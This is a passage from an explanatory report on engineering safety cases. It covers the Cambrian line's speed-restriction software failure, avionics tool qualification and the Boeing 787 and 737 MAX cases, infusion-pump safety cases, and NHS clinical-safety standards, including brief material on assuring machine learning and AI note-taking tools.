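Other reviewers were also poorly placed to find the flaw. Network Rail set up expert groups for the project, but it did not ask them or the assessor to examine GEST's requirements critically. The body that certified the system against European interoperability rules did not have to study GEST in detail, because those rules did not cover it. RAIB considered that Network Rail, as client, should have recognised the shortcomings, though it probably lacked the experience at the time to review the requirements rigorously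 enough.

### Why the French line changed its memory

On the French high-speed line, track maintenance staff apply and remove temporary restrictions from a GEST terminal in a separate building, and the signallers have no such terminal. With the restrictions in volatile memory, the signallers would have had to ask the maintenance staff to verify them and unlock the radio block centre after every restart. To avoid this, the project moved the restrictions into non-volatile memory, so they survived a restart and nobody had to check them.

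The change removed the design weakness, although nobody had made it for that reason. In Wales, the signallers had a GEST terminal beside them, so the check was easy to do and there was no similar pressure to remove it. Engineers could have added non-volatile memory to the Cambrian radio block centre even after it entered service. Ansaldo told RAIB that it had not considered this necessary because the signallers' visual check already provided the cross-check, but that check was itself faulty.

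A project that borrows a safety argument from another needs to record which version the argument describes, and someone has to reassess the argument when the original changes. The railway software standard already has a similar rule requiring users to justify each new version of a testing tool or compiler. Under such a rule, the Cambrian team would have learned about the new French memory. That might not have been enough, since the French made the change for convenience and had not reported a fault. But it would have prompted someone to ask why one line could do without a check that the other line's safety depended on.

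### Could GEST have had a product safety case?

Hitachi later told RAIB that a product safety case for GEST would not have been possible, because GEST runs on a commercially available hardware and software platform. Hitachi said the safety analysis therefore went into the safety case for the control centre.

It is true that a supplier that buys in an operating system or a database usually cannot show how it was developed, and would struggle to claim a high integrity level for the resulting product. But a product safety case also has to define the conditions under which the product meets its target, and the supplier can still do that when using a commercial platform. For GEST, one condition could have been: "Do not use the display to verify an upload unless the display data reaches it by an independent path." Anyone working on the Cambrian safety case would then have had to show that the system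 met this condition or pass it on.

RAIB found the documents that Ansaldo did produce an inadequate substitute for a product safety case, because they failed to identify the integrity that GEST needed when it stored restrictions and sent them again after a restart. It concluded that a rigorous product safety case "or equivalent" would probably have exposed the shortcomings in the software.

### What stopped the thread

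A corrupted database most likely caused the Operation thread to stop, though investigators never established the cause for certain. GEST stored each restriction twice, once by its position in kilometres and once by its distance from a beacon on the track, and gave both records the same identity. When a standby server took over, its Operation thread read the database and matched the pairs. In the laboratory, engineers found that if a corrupted identity left a record unpaired, the thread stopped with an "unknown exception".

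The events of 20 October fit this explanation. While staff were trying to restore the service, a technician saw the same message on the standby server after it had copied the main server's database. The main server recovered once staff cleared its database. The restrictions had loaded correctly after the previous restart on 27 September, so any corruption must have happened in the 22 days between the two restarts. The software might have written a record wrongly, the disk might have failed, or a maintainer might have changed a character by accident, though the maintenance journal has no entry for anyone opening the database in that period.

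Staff had deleted the database and overwritten GEST's event log during the recovery, destroying evidence that could have settled the question. RAIB therefore could not exclude electromagnetic interference, a power fault, a timing problem or an unidentified software error. Brown cautions more generally that finding one failure that matches the evidence does not rule out others.

The uncertainty about what stopped the Operation thread matters little for the safety argument, because the upload and the display would have failed together whatever the cause. With the thread stopped, GEST would have looked normal until it restarted or someone tried to change a restriction, so the fault may have been present for some time before 19 October.

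### The recommendations and their status

RAIB made five recommendations. The Office of Rail and Road, which regulates Britain's railways, followed them up and reported back in letters from Oliver Stewart, its manager for RAIB recommendations. Stewart (2021), Stewart (2023) and Stewart (2024) followed his letter of December 2020.

| Recommendation | Addressed to | Reported action | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
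| 1. A mandatory procedure for clients that buy high-integrity software | Network Rail | A new industry standard, RIS-0745-CCS | Closed, March 2023 |
| 2. A review of the supplier's safety processes | Hitachi | A review of its processes for design, validation and records | Implemented, December 2020 |
| 3. Better sharing of lessons from software failures | Network Rail | A library of case studies, mainly from outside rail | Closed, March 2024 |
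| 4. Preserving data after a failure | Network Rail and Hitachi | An instruction to save data before restarting systems | Implemented, May 2021 |
| 5. A SIL 4 technical solution for restrictions after a restart | Hitachi | Non-volatile memory, in use since May 2022 | Closed, March 2024 |

According to RAIB's *Recommendation(s) Status* (2023), "closed" means only that the regulator believes the organisation considered the recommendation and gave either evidence of action or a justification for taking none. By June 2023, the third and fifth recommendations were still open, and RAIB had recorded no concerns about any of the five.

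The evidence behind the second recommendation looks weak. When the regulator asked what safety analysis Hitachi now performs, Hitachi mostly referred to its internal procedures and the standards they follow. It did report two relevant changes. Its safety analyses now consider several failures at once, and it now checks its software tools according to classes T1 to T3, which the 2001 edition of the software standard had not required.

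The fifth recommendation led to the most important change and took the longest to carry out. Hitachi first proposed to finish by December 2020, then by June 2021. Network Rail began using the new system in May 2022, more than four and a half years after the incident. Hitachi planned to reuse the later French version of GEST for the restrictions and keep the old Cambrian version, on separate servers, to display train information.

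Tests showed that the 2017 failure could no longer occur. According to Stewart, however, testing was not a significant part of the case for the software's integrity, because conventional tests cannot guarantee how software will behave. That case rests on compliance with the European development standards. Ansaldo developed the original GEST under earlier editions of the same standards, so compliance alone would be weak reassurance. The change in design is a better reason for confidence, because the radio block centre now keeps its restrictions through a restart and signallers no longer have to confirm that the restrictions have come back.

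## Avionics: qualified tools, operating limits and the Boeing 737 MAX

Civil aviation authorities mostly approve aircraft against prescribed objectives, and engineers do not always call the supporting evidence a safety case. A manufacturer must show, by analysis, testing or both, that its design meets a long list of regulations. It submits this evidence to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States and to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in the European Union.

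The paperwork still contains the same kinds of condition, but in separate documents. Tool conditions are in the software plans, operating limits are in the flight and maintenance manuals, and expectations of the crew are in the safety assessment. The safety assessment is the closest thing to a safety argument. In it, the manufacturer lists the failures that could endanger the aircraft and classifies each as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The class determines how rare the failure must be and how strictly engineers must develop any software that could cause it.

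For software, most suppliers follow DO-178C, a standard from the American body RTCA with an equivalent European edition. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) describes it as an acceptable way to comply with the regulations, though not the only one. Software levels run from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where a failure would not affect safety. DO-178C sets 71 objectives for level A and 26 for level D. The supplier states in a plan how it will meet each objective, does the work and then summarises the evidence.

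This approach makes projects easy to compare, and suppliers cannot avoid an inconvenient test by arguing against it. But it does not require them to explain why the objectives, taken together, make a particular aircraft safe.

### How a tool can do harm

Qualifying a tool means providing evidence that engineers can trust it for its job. An avionics supplier has to do this only when it relies on the tool's output without fully checking that output. Compilers usually need no qualification because engineers test the compiled program itself. The railway rules, by contrast, put compilers in their strictest class.

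DO-178C has three criteria for judging what an error in a tool could do. LDRA's *DO-330 Test Tool Qualification*, a briefing from a company that sells testing tools, gives their wording:

- The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A generator that turns design diagrams into code is an example.
- The tool automates one check, and the supplier uses the result to justify cutting back on other checks or on development work.
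- The tool could miss an error in the job it does, but the supplier cuts nothing else. An example is a program that checks whether code follows the company's coding rules.

DO-178B, the previous edition of the standard, had only "development tools" and "verification tools". *DO-330/ED-215* (Pothon, 2013) explains why DO-178C splits the verification tools in two. DO-178C requires several layers of checking because each may catch what another misses, so a tool that lets the supplier remove a layer needs stronger evidence.

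A companion standard, DO-330, sets out what that evidence must be. It has five tool qualification levels, of which TQL-1 is the strictest. The level depends on the criterion and on the software that the tool helps to build or check:

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Tool could insert an error | Tool's check replaces other checks | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
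| A | Catastrophic | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | Hazardous | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | Major | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | Minor | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At the top of this scale, qualifying a code generator takes about as much effort as developing the airborne software. At TQL-5, the user needs no information from the tool's developer, but must write down what the tool has to do and show that it does so on the user's own machines. For TQL-4, someone must also describe every function of the tool, give some detail of its architecture and verify that the tool matches the description.

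Suppose a supplier is writing level A software for a generator controller. One of its worries is integer overflow, which happens when a number grows too large for the memory set aside for it. The supplier buys a static analyser, a program that examines source code without running it. The qualification level depends on how the supplier uses it:

- The supplier checks the code against its coding rules with the analyser and does all its other checks as usual. The analyser needs TQL-5.
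- The analyser reports that no overflow is possible, and the supplier therefore drops the tests that would run the software with very large numbers. The analyser now needs TQL-4.
- The supplier lets the analyser rewrite the code to prevent overflows, and nobody checks the new code. The analyser needs TQL-1.

If the vendor cannot supply the evidence for TQL-4, the supplier can instead qualify the analyser at TQL-5 and run the tests. Pothon also describes a route in which the supplier starts at TQL-5 and keeps a record of the tests. If the tests never find anything that the analyser missed, the supplier can propose to move up to TQL-4 and drop the tests.

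Such a record can be weaker evidence than it seems. If an analyser missed an overflow on one project in ten, tests on 30 projects would still have a 4% chance of finding nothing (0.9³⁰). And if the programmers rarely wrote code that could overflow, a clean record would mostly reflect their skill.

### Why qualification covers one use in one environment

According to Pothon, vendors cannot sell tools that need no further work from the user, because qualification applies only to a specific system whose software plan states how the supplier intends to use the tool. One reason for this restriction is that different uses can require different evidence, as they did for the analyser.

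The environment can also change a tool's results. Suppose the analyser has a setting for the size of integers on the aircraft's processor. If someone leaves it at 64 bits and the controller uses 32, the analyser's results will be correct for 64-bit integers but can miss overflows that would occur on the aircraft. A test on the vendor's computers would not reveal the mistake.

DO-330 therefore divides the work between the tool's developer and its user. For a commercial tool, the vendor can write general requirements and test the tool against them once. The user adds the limits of its own project, checks that the requirements cover everything it relies on the tool to do, and tests the tool in the environment where its engineers will run it. At every tool qualification level, including TQL-5, the user must also check whether any known bug undermines the claim.

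Part of this work has to be revisited after a later change. The FAA expects an impact analysis whether the user only upgrades its workstations or the vendor changes the tool. The user can usually assess a workstation upgrade without the vendor's help, but a change to the tool requires someone to work out which tests to repeat. A supplier can reuse a qualified tool as it stands only if the version, requirements and environment are the same and the new project needs no stricter level.

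Suppliers sometimes use a qualified tool to check the output of an unqualified one. They must then show that no single error could affect both, for example through a software library that the two tools share. The signallers' check on the Cambrian line failed because of this weakness. Pothon lists separate development teams and different technical methods among the ways to avoid it.

### The 248-day limit on the Boeing 787

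A counter overflow fault did reach an aircraft in service, the Boeing 787. The FAA (2015) warned in an airworthiness directive that a 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating current. A software counter in the four generator control units, which manage the power from the aircraft's generators, would overflow and send the units into a failsafe mode, and the crew could lose control of the aircraft. According to IndustryWeek's *FAA Warns Boeing 787 Bug Could Shut Off Aircraft Power*, Boeing found the fault itself, and all four units would fail at the same moment in any phase of flight.

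Four units that run the same software and start at the same time reach the overflow at the same time, so having four gives no protection against it. Four units normally protect an aircraft against the failure of one, because if each had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given flight, all four would fail together once in 10¹⁶ flights.

The figure of 248 days suggests how the counter worked, although this is an inference from the number alone. A common way to store a whole number uses 32 bits, one of which marks whether the number is negative. The largest value is then 2³¹ − 1, or 2,147,483,647. If the counter rises by one every hundredth of a second, it passes that value after:

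2³¹ ÷ 100 = 21,474,836 seconds, and 21,474,836 ÷ 86,400 = 248.6 days

At the next step the count would jump to a large negative number, and software that relies on time increasing might treat this as a fault. A 32-bit counter without negative numbers that advances every 5 milliseconds would reach its limit after exactly the same time, so the duration doesn't show which design Boeing's supplier used.

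An ordinary test would be unlikely to find such a fault, because few test rigs run continuously for eight months. To find it, a tester would have to start the counter close to its limit, which is the kind of test the supplier in the earlier example wanted to drop.

Until new software was ready, a legally binding FAA directive required all operators of the 787 to switch off its electrical power as a repeated maintenance task. An airline's engineering department works out which aircraft the directive covers and adds the task to their maintenance programme. Planners schedule the task for a particular night and issue a work card. A technician switches off the power, restores it and signs the card, and the airline keeps the record for inspectors.

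The technician can do all this without knowing about the counter. But one who knows that the units keep counting while they have power will realise that stopping the engines is not enough if the aircraft stays connected to ground power.

The interval also has to allow for a missed task. If an airline schedules the task every 120 days and misses one, the next comes at 240 days, eight days before the overflow. With an interval of 200 days, a single missed task could take the aircraft past the limit.

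According to the US Department of Transportation, the FAA proposed in 2017 to replace the 2015 directive because Boeing had developed new software for the units, and a 2018 directive made that software mandatory. The airlines' technicians had therefore compensated for a design fault for about three years.

The FAA could not have listed this limit when it first approved the 787, because nobody knew about it. The directive let the FAA add a condition to every aircraft of the type years after approval and give each airline a specific task. Under the FAA's software guidance, a supplier that wants to reuse approved software in a later project must also check the software's history for directives, problems in service and unresolved faults, and plan how to deal with any that affect safety.

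### The pilot in the 737 MAX safety assessment

Boeing's safety assessment for the 737 MAX relied on pilots to act within seconds, whereas a technician has months to switch off the power on a 787.

The MAX has larger engines than the previous 737, and they tended to push its nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing added a software function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to counter this. When an angle-of-attack sensor gave a high reading in manual flight with the flaps up, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. If the reading was still high five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS moved the stabiliser again.

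Boeing's engineers had to consider what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined their reasoning in 2019, after two crashes. According to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, Boeing assumed that:

- pilots would readily recognise the problem and could counter it with the normal controls, without a special procedure
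- they would not need exceptional skill or strength
- they would act immediately to reduce the force on the control column
- they would follow the emergency procedures that they had learned by heart

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models. The assumptions were consistent with FAA guidance, which also used the word "immediate" and gave no number of seconds in the passage the NTSB cites. A US House committee, which published its own investigation in September 2020, gave the response time in federal guidelines as four seconds. The committee also reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic.

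Those six seconds matter because MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds at a time on the Lion Air aircraft. If the stabiliser moved at a steady speed, a pilot who reacted after four seconds would stop it after 40% of the movement, while one who took ten seconds would have to recover from all of it.

Boeing classed mistaken MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", on the assumption that pilots would respond promptly. This class covers failures that reduce control of the aircraft, remove some of its backup systems or add to the crew's workload. Engineers usually interpret it as allowing about one failure in 100,000 flight hours, compared with one in a billion for a catastrophic failure. A single fault must also never cause a catastrophic failure, but the original version of MCAS could activate on a false reading from one sensor.

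The severity class also affects the software requirements. A major failure by itself calls for level C, at which a code generator needs TQL-3, while a catastrophic one calls for level A and TQL-1. An assumption about how fast pilots react can therefore determine how much evidence engineers need for a code generator. The computer that ran MCAS had other functions, so its software may have met a stricter level because of them.

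A rough calculation shows how reliably crews had to recover for Boeing's assumption to hold. Suppose a false reading triggers MCAS once in 100,000 flight hours, the highest rate allowed for a failure classed as major. Keeping fatal outcomes below one in a billion flight hours would then require crews to fail to recover in fewer than one in 10,000 activations (10⁻⁹ ÷ 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻⁴). Boeing would have needed strong evidence about ordinary airline pilots to support that figure.

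### What the simulator left out

Boeing tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator by moving the stabiliser at the speed and for the time that MCAS would. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and noticed the nose drop. When Boeing gave MCAS more power at low speeds in March 2016, pilots reassessed the hazard in a simulator, and its classification did not change.

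Boeing told the NTSB that it wanted to study the response to a mistaken activation whatever the cause. This is a reasonable way to cover many faults with one test, but Boeing did not simulate the other warnings set off by a false sensor reading, which was the cause in both accidents. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *NTSB raises pilot overload issue* (2019) reports that Dana Schulze, the NTSB's director of aviation safety, pointed out that nobody had evaluated the actual scenario in the simulator.

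On each of the three flights that the NTSB reviewed, the captain's control column began to shake, the warning that the wing is about to lose lift. The crew also saw messages that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings differed. Each warning has its own likely causes and checklist, and a shaking column is a cue for the pilot to lower the nose. MCAS then lowered the nose by itself.

| Flight | Gap between the two sensors | What the crew did | Outcome |
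|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, the flight before the accident | About 20° | Countered several MCAS movements, then cut off the electric trim and turned the trim wheel by hand | Landed |
| Lion Air 610, 29 October 2018 | About 20° | Countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, but not fully at the end | Crashed, 189 deaths |
| Ethiopian Airlines 302, 10 March 2019 | About 59° | Countered two movements and cut off the electric trim, which later came back on | Crashed, 157 deaths |

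None of the three crews, including the one that landed safely, responded as Boeing had assumed. Three flights are too few to estimate how often crews would fail, especially since investigators examined them because two had crashed. But they are enough to show that it was implausible to expect only one failure to recover in 10,000.

Boeing had also assumed that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it. In these flights, the movements were intermittent. On Lion Air 610, MCAS stopped after about ten seconds and the pilots brought the nose back up. Each correction would have seemed to work, but MCAS began again a few seconds later. During the last six minutes, this cycle repeated on average at least every 18 seconds.

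Airlines could not easily have prepared their pilots either. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette quotes Dennis Tajer, a spokesman for the American Airlines pilots' union, as saying that pilots did not know about the system. A prompt response from the crew was a resource condition, but Boeing recorded it as an assumption, so no airline was responsible for ensuring it.

### A written procedure, then a new design

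On 7 November 2018, nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA turned the assumption into an explicit instruction. In an emergency directive, it described the signs of a false sensor reading and told pilots to carry out the runaway stabiliser procedure. They had to set two switches to cutout, which disconnects the electric trim, and leave them there for the rest of the flight.

The Ethiopian crew discussed those switches and then apparently used them. By then the stabiliser was already pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to fly level. About 32 seconds before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, which suggests that someone had turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated five seconds later. The instruction specified what pilots should do, but it did not give them more time or make the aircraft easier to hold.

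The NTSB sent seven recommendations to the FAA in September 2019. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reconsider every MAX assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, accounting for all the warnings a crew might face. It also asked the FAA to have manufacturers of other large passenger aircraft do the same, and to notify foreign regulators of the problem. The remaining recommendations covered better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and cockpit systems that show which action matters most.

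Boeing followed guidance on safety assessments that dated from 1988. In 2002, the FAA and the industry jointly reported that they had no way to estimate the probability of human error with a particular design, and that the existing qualitative methods were not very satisfactory. The NTSB thought that better methods probably existed by 2019 but that the FAA still did not require them.

Boeing used assumptions the FAA allowed. But the FAA's guidance lets a manufacturer assume the crew will respond correctly partly because the manufacturer has shown that its warnings minimize crew errors. To show this for a false sensor reading, Boeing would have had to examine the warnings that the reading triggers.

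In October 2019, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel that the FAA convened from NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, reported that the certification documents did not evaluate MCAS as a complete and integrated function. It also found that separate groups within the FAA had received information about MCAS in fragments. A reviewer who saw only the stabiliser analysis would have had little reason to think about airspeed warnings. The panel recommended that the FAA involve experts in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, throughout the certification process.

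Boeing had begun work on new MCAS software before the NTSB published its report. The FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays off if they disagree. It activates once for each high reading, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. The FAA also required new simulator training, but the software changes matter more because they make a slow pilot reaction much less dangerous.

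### European proposals for machine learning

EASA's proposals for machine learning raise the same issue about people. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. It suggests that regulators ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal as well as normal operations. Answering that question honestly for MCAS would have required a simulator test with every warning active.

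EASA published its first formal proposal, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act. A second was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). EASA (2026) released a draft of its third concept paper on AI in June. The draft extends earlier guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and to operations with no human present.

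Operating limits are central to the evidence EASA requires. An applicant must show that its system works safely within a declared "operational domain", and regulators should ask what the domain's boundaries are and which uses it excludes. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, names the operational domain among the main subjects of the 2025 proposal.

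It is harder to turn such a domain into something engineers can train and test a model on. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) identifies this as a gap in EASA's framework. The operational domain describes where the whole system may work. The part containing the neural network needs its own operational design domain, and developers need to trace each limit between the two domains, but EASA gives them little guidance on how to do this.

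Suppose a camera system helps pilots find the runway, and its operational domain is "daylight approaches to paved runways, with visibility of at least 5 km". Engineers have to turn this into ranges of distance, viewing angle, brightness and contrast for the neural network. A low winter sun still counts as "daylight", so the aircraft is within its permitted domain, but the sun may cause glare that appears in none of the training images and that the network has not learned to handle.

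Covering the domain takes a lot of data. If the engineers distinguish five distances, four heights of the sun, three runway surfaces and four seasons, they have 240 combinations. To show with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 1% of runways in each combination, they need about 300 independent images for each, with no misses, or about 72,000 images in total. Including rain as a condition would require more.

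EASA's 2026 paper applies the same principle as DO-178C to AI-based tools. An organisation may not need to qualify a tool if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should if it relies on the output for safety without such a check. Suppose an airline uses an AI model to look for cracks in photographs of engine blades. The airline may not need to qualify the model if inspectors still examine every blade, but it does need to if they skip the blades that the model clears.

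The software that trains a neural network raises a different issue because the model it produces runs on the aircraft. EASA covers this software mainly under "AI assurance", reasoning that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. The agency expects control over data and configurations but does not prescribe particular tools.

Training software could insert an error into airborne software, so under the criteria in DO-178C it would need TQL-1 for a level A system. A supplier can reach that level with a code generator by writing down every rule that turns a design into code and testing that the generator follows them. Training software has no comparable rules for what each number in the network should be. The supplier would have to rely on testing the finished network throughout its operational domain, and if the engineers had left a condition such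 as low winter sun out of that domain, the tests would omit it too.

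## Medical devices: infusion pumps and the NHS's paired safety cases

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks makers of infusion pumps for a "safety case", a term aviation authorities do not always use for their own evidence. Infusion pumps deliver drugs or liquid food into a patient's body at a set rate. England's National Health Service (NHS) has a wider rule for health software, which requires one safety case from the supplier and another from the hospital that uses the software.

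### Why the FDA asked pump makers for safety cases

From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, including deaths, according to its *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010). Firms recalled pumps 87 times in those years. The FDA classified 14 of these recalls as Class I, meaning there is a reasonable probability that the product will cause death or serious harm. It classified another 70 as Class II, meaning the product may cause temporary or reversible harm, or the chance of serious harm is remote.

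US healthcare settings had an estimated two million pumps in 2006, so the reports came to roughly one a year for every 180 pumps. This is not a failure rate, because staff do not report every fault and some reports describe mistakes by staff. The causes are more informative. One pump's software sometimes registered a single press of the zero key as two, which would turn a rate of 10 into 100. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse who typed 154, the weight in pounds of a 70 kg patient, into a field for kilograms would more than double a dose based on weight.

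The FDA had handled such failures one at a time, and the same problems kept returning across makers and types of pump. Its usual approval route for pumps, the "510(k)" process, did little to stop this. A maker shows that its new pump is as safe and effective as one already legally on sale, so the new pump can pass even if it shares a weakness with the old one.

The FDA expects most new or modified pumps to differ technically from the older pump used for comparison, so the maker has to explain how each difference affects safety. The agency's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014) recommends a "safety assurance case" for this purpose. The guidance is not binding, and a maker may propose another approach that satisfies the law.

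### What a pump maker must argue

The top claim has to cover the people who will use the pump and the conditions in which they will use it. Beneath it, the maker argues that it has dealt with the causes of four hazards: an error in the amount or timing of a dose, the wrong substance, contamination, and physical injury such as a burn or an air bubble in the blood. The FDA groups the possible causes under eight sources and expects each maker to add its own:

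| Source | Example of a hazard | Possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | Air in the tube | Nobody filled the tube properly before use |
| Environmental | Pump malfunctions | Interference from a mobile phone |
| Electrical | Battery fails | Battery is empty or overcharged |
| Hardware | Pump gives no alarm | A sensor has failed |
| Software | Pump runs the wrong version | Someone loaded the wrong drug library |
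| Mechanical | Pump receives the wrong dose setting | A key is stuck |
| Biological and chemical | Drug loses strength | The drug sticks to the pump's materials |
| Use | Infusion stops too early | The user does not notice a low battery |

A flat battery counts as both an "electrical" and a "use" hazard. The FDA defines the pump system to include the user, the patient and the surroundings, so a manufacturer cannot exclude a nurse's failure to notice the flat battery from its safety case by calling it the nurse's mistake.

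For every hazardous situation, the maker must name at least one control and show that it works in the finished design. It must justify the pass mark for each test and argue separately that its list of hazards is complete. It must also consider whether a control could itself cause harm. For example, a pump that stops the drug to save power for its alarm would cause the interruption that the alarm is meant to prevent.

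FDA reviewers compare the argument with reports from pumps already in use. If a maker claims that nurses always notice the low-battery light, reports of unnoticed flat batteries on similar pumps would count against that claim.

### A battery that fails during a transfer

Suppose a patient in intensive care needs a scan in another building. A pump is delivering a drug that keeps up the patient's blood pressure and wears off within minutes. A porter and a nurse unplug the pump and take it with the bed.

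The maker's claim is that the pump will deliver the drug without interruption during any transfer of up to two hours. Three smaller claims support it:

- A fully charged battery runs the pump for at least two hours.
- The pump sounds an alarm at least 30 minutes before the battery is empty.
- Someone hears the alarm and connects the pump to a power supply in time.

A new battery runs the pump for four hours. If it loses 20% of its remaining capacity each year, the figures change as follows:

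| Age of battery | Running time | Time of a correct alarm |
|---|---|---|
| New | 4 h | 3 h 30 min |
| 2 years | 2 h 34 min | 2 h 4 min |
| 3 years | 2 h 3 min | 1 h 33 min |
| 4 years | 1 h 38 min | 1 h 8 min |

With a two-year-old battery, the pump can complete a two-hour transfer without sounding its alarm. With a three-year-old battery it has three minutes to spare, and with a four-year-old battery it stops 22 minutes too early. The maker's first claim therefore needs the condition that the hospital's equipment technicians replace the battery every 24 months. Ward staff must also keep the pump plugged in until the transfer, and whoever plans the transfer must keep it under two hours or send a spare pump.

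The alarm is a backup for a missed battery replacement only if the pump correctly estimates how long an old battery will last. If its software assumes the capacity of a new battery, the alarm is due at 3 hours 30 minutes, nearly two hours after a four-year-old battery has died. The missed replacement would then both shorten the battery's life and make the alarm too late. To avoid this, the maker can have the pump measure the battery's actual capacity, and should test the alarm with old batteries as well as new ones.

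The claim that someone hears the alarm needs evidence from real transfers. The FDA lists background noise and frequent false alarms among the reasons users miss or ignore a pump's signals, and some users muffle the speaker. A test in a quiet laboratory would leave out the noise of the lift, the corridor and the other machines on the bed.

### Why warnings rank below safer design

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, puts the ways of controlling a risk in order of priority. The maker should first try to make the design itself safe, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information for users, such as warnings, instructions and training. For the pump, the choices might be:

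1. Fit a battery that still lasts two hours after four years. With the same rate of ageing, it would need to last about 4.9 hours when new.
2. Have the pump measure the battery's capacity every night and sound an alarm when it falls too low.
3. Print "Replace battery every 24 months" on the case.

Unlike a larger battery, the label works only if a technician reads it, orders the part and fits it on time, for every pump. In a hospital with 800 pumps, if technicians missed 3% of replacements, 24 pumps would have overdue batteries, and a nurse could not tell which ones by looking.

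The FDA notes that users ignore a pump's warnings when they appear too often, and that users get into the habit of bypassing dose limits that do not suit their patients. A maker that adds a warning for every remaining risk can therefore make its important warnings less effective.

Britain's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, applies the same order to AI products that take clinical notes. In *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), it calls warnings the lowest level of risk reduction and tells manufacturers to use design and other protections first, including against foreseeable misuse.

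Most of the application conditions in earlier sections belong at the bottom of this order because they tell someone else what to do. Some are unavoidable, since a pump maker can't control the length of a hospital's scanner queue. But the ranking gives a reviewer reason to ask why the supplier could not remove each condition by design. For example, relying on the battery label would be unjustified if a nightly capacity check were easy to add.

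### Software that the maker did not write

A pump maker usually buys in some of its software, such as the operating system. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, calls this "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers products developed for general use and older code without adequate development records. Where a failure could contribute to injury, the maker must record:

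- the software's name, its supplier and the exact version
- what it has to do in the device and how well it has to perform
- the hardware and other software that it needs in order to work properly
- whether any fault on the supplier's published list could lead to a hazardous situation

The maker must also plan how it will handle upgrades, bug fixes and the end of the supplier's support. The standard requires the maker to state the conditions under which the device can use the software, but not to reconstruct how someone else developed it.

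Suppose one of the 140 known faults listed for the pump's operating system is that the system clock stops whenever the processor sleeps to save power. The battery gauge uses the clock to work out how much charge is left, and the processor sleeps half the time, so the gauge would count two hours of use as one. The maker could switch off sleep mode, which would drain the battery faster, or add a separate clock chip. The chip would then go on the list of hardware that the software needs, and if a purchasing manager later removed the chip to save money, the hazard would return.

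The FDA asks for more detail about faults that a maker leaves in its pump, including where each fault is in the code and which other parts of the software use that code. A maker without the source code may be unable to provide this. The agency has separate guidance for off-the-shelf software.

Large language models fit this scheme less well. Many AI note-taking tools use a general-purpose model, often from another company. The toolmaker can record the model's name and version if the provider keeps versions fixed, but a list of known faults is of limited use when the main fault is that the model may write down something nobody said. An engineer can avoid the known trigger for a clock that stops during sleep, but an invented symptom has no known trigger. The toolmaker can only measure how often the model invents symptoms in a particular kind of consultation and then add controls. The record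 has to give this rate, and someone must measure it again for each new version of the model.

### DCB0129 and DCB0160

NHS England has two matching standards for health IT. DCB0129 applies to the organisation that develops a product, and DCB0160 to the organisation that deploys it. Each organisation must run a clinical risk management process, keep a hazard log and produce a clinical safety case report. It must also appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in risk management, to oversee this work.

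A railway operator accounts for each condition its supplier lists, but a hospital goes further and writes its own safety case. The *DCB0160 Clinical Safety Case Report addendum template*, which the software firm Concentric Health wrote for its customers, shows the usual sequence. The hospital reviews the supplier's safety documents, then keeps its own hazard log with local factors, local controls and an assessment of the remaining risk. Staff add new hazards they find during live use.

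Both standards date from 2009 and their current versions from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. They remain in force, but NHS bodies only have to "have regard to" them. Since July 2025 the underlying law has allowed standards that NHS bodies must comply with, and since February 2026 it has also allowed duties on IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions. A public consultation on both standards ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*.

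Before the consultation, NHS England held 11 focus groups with suppliers, care providers and safety officers. All of them wanted the standards to stay mandatory. They also found important gaps, including AI governance, monitoring after a product goes live and guidance on the resources needed for safety work.

### One missing allergy in two hazard logs

AI note-taking tools, which the NHS calls ambient scribes, listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its third version, tells hospitals to obtain the supplier's DCB0129 safety case report and complete their own DCB0160 documents. It lists missing information among the hazards to consider.

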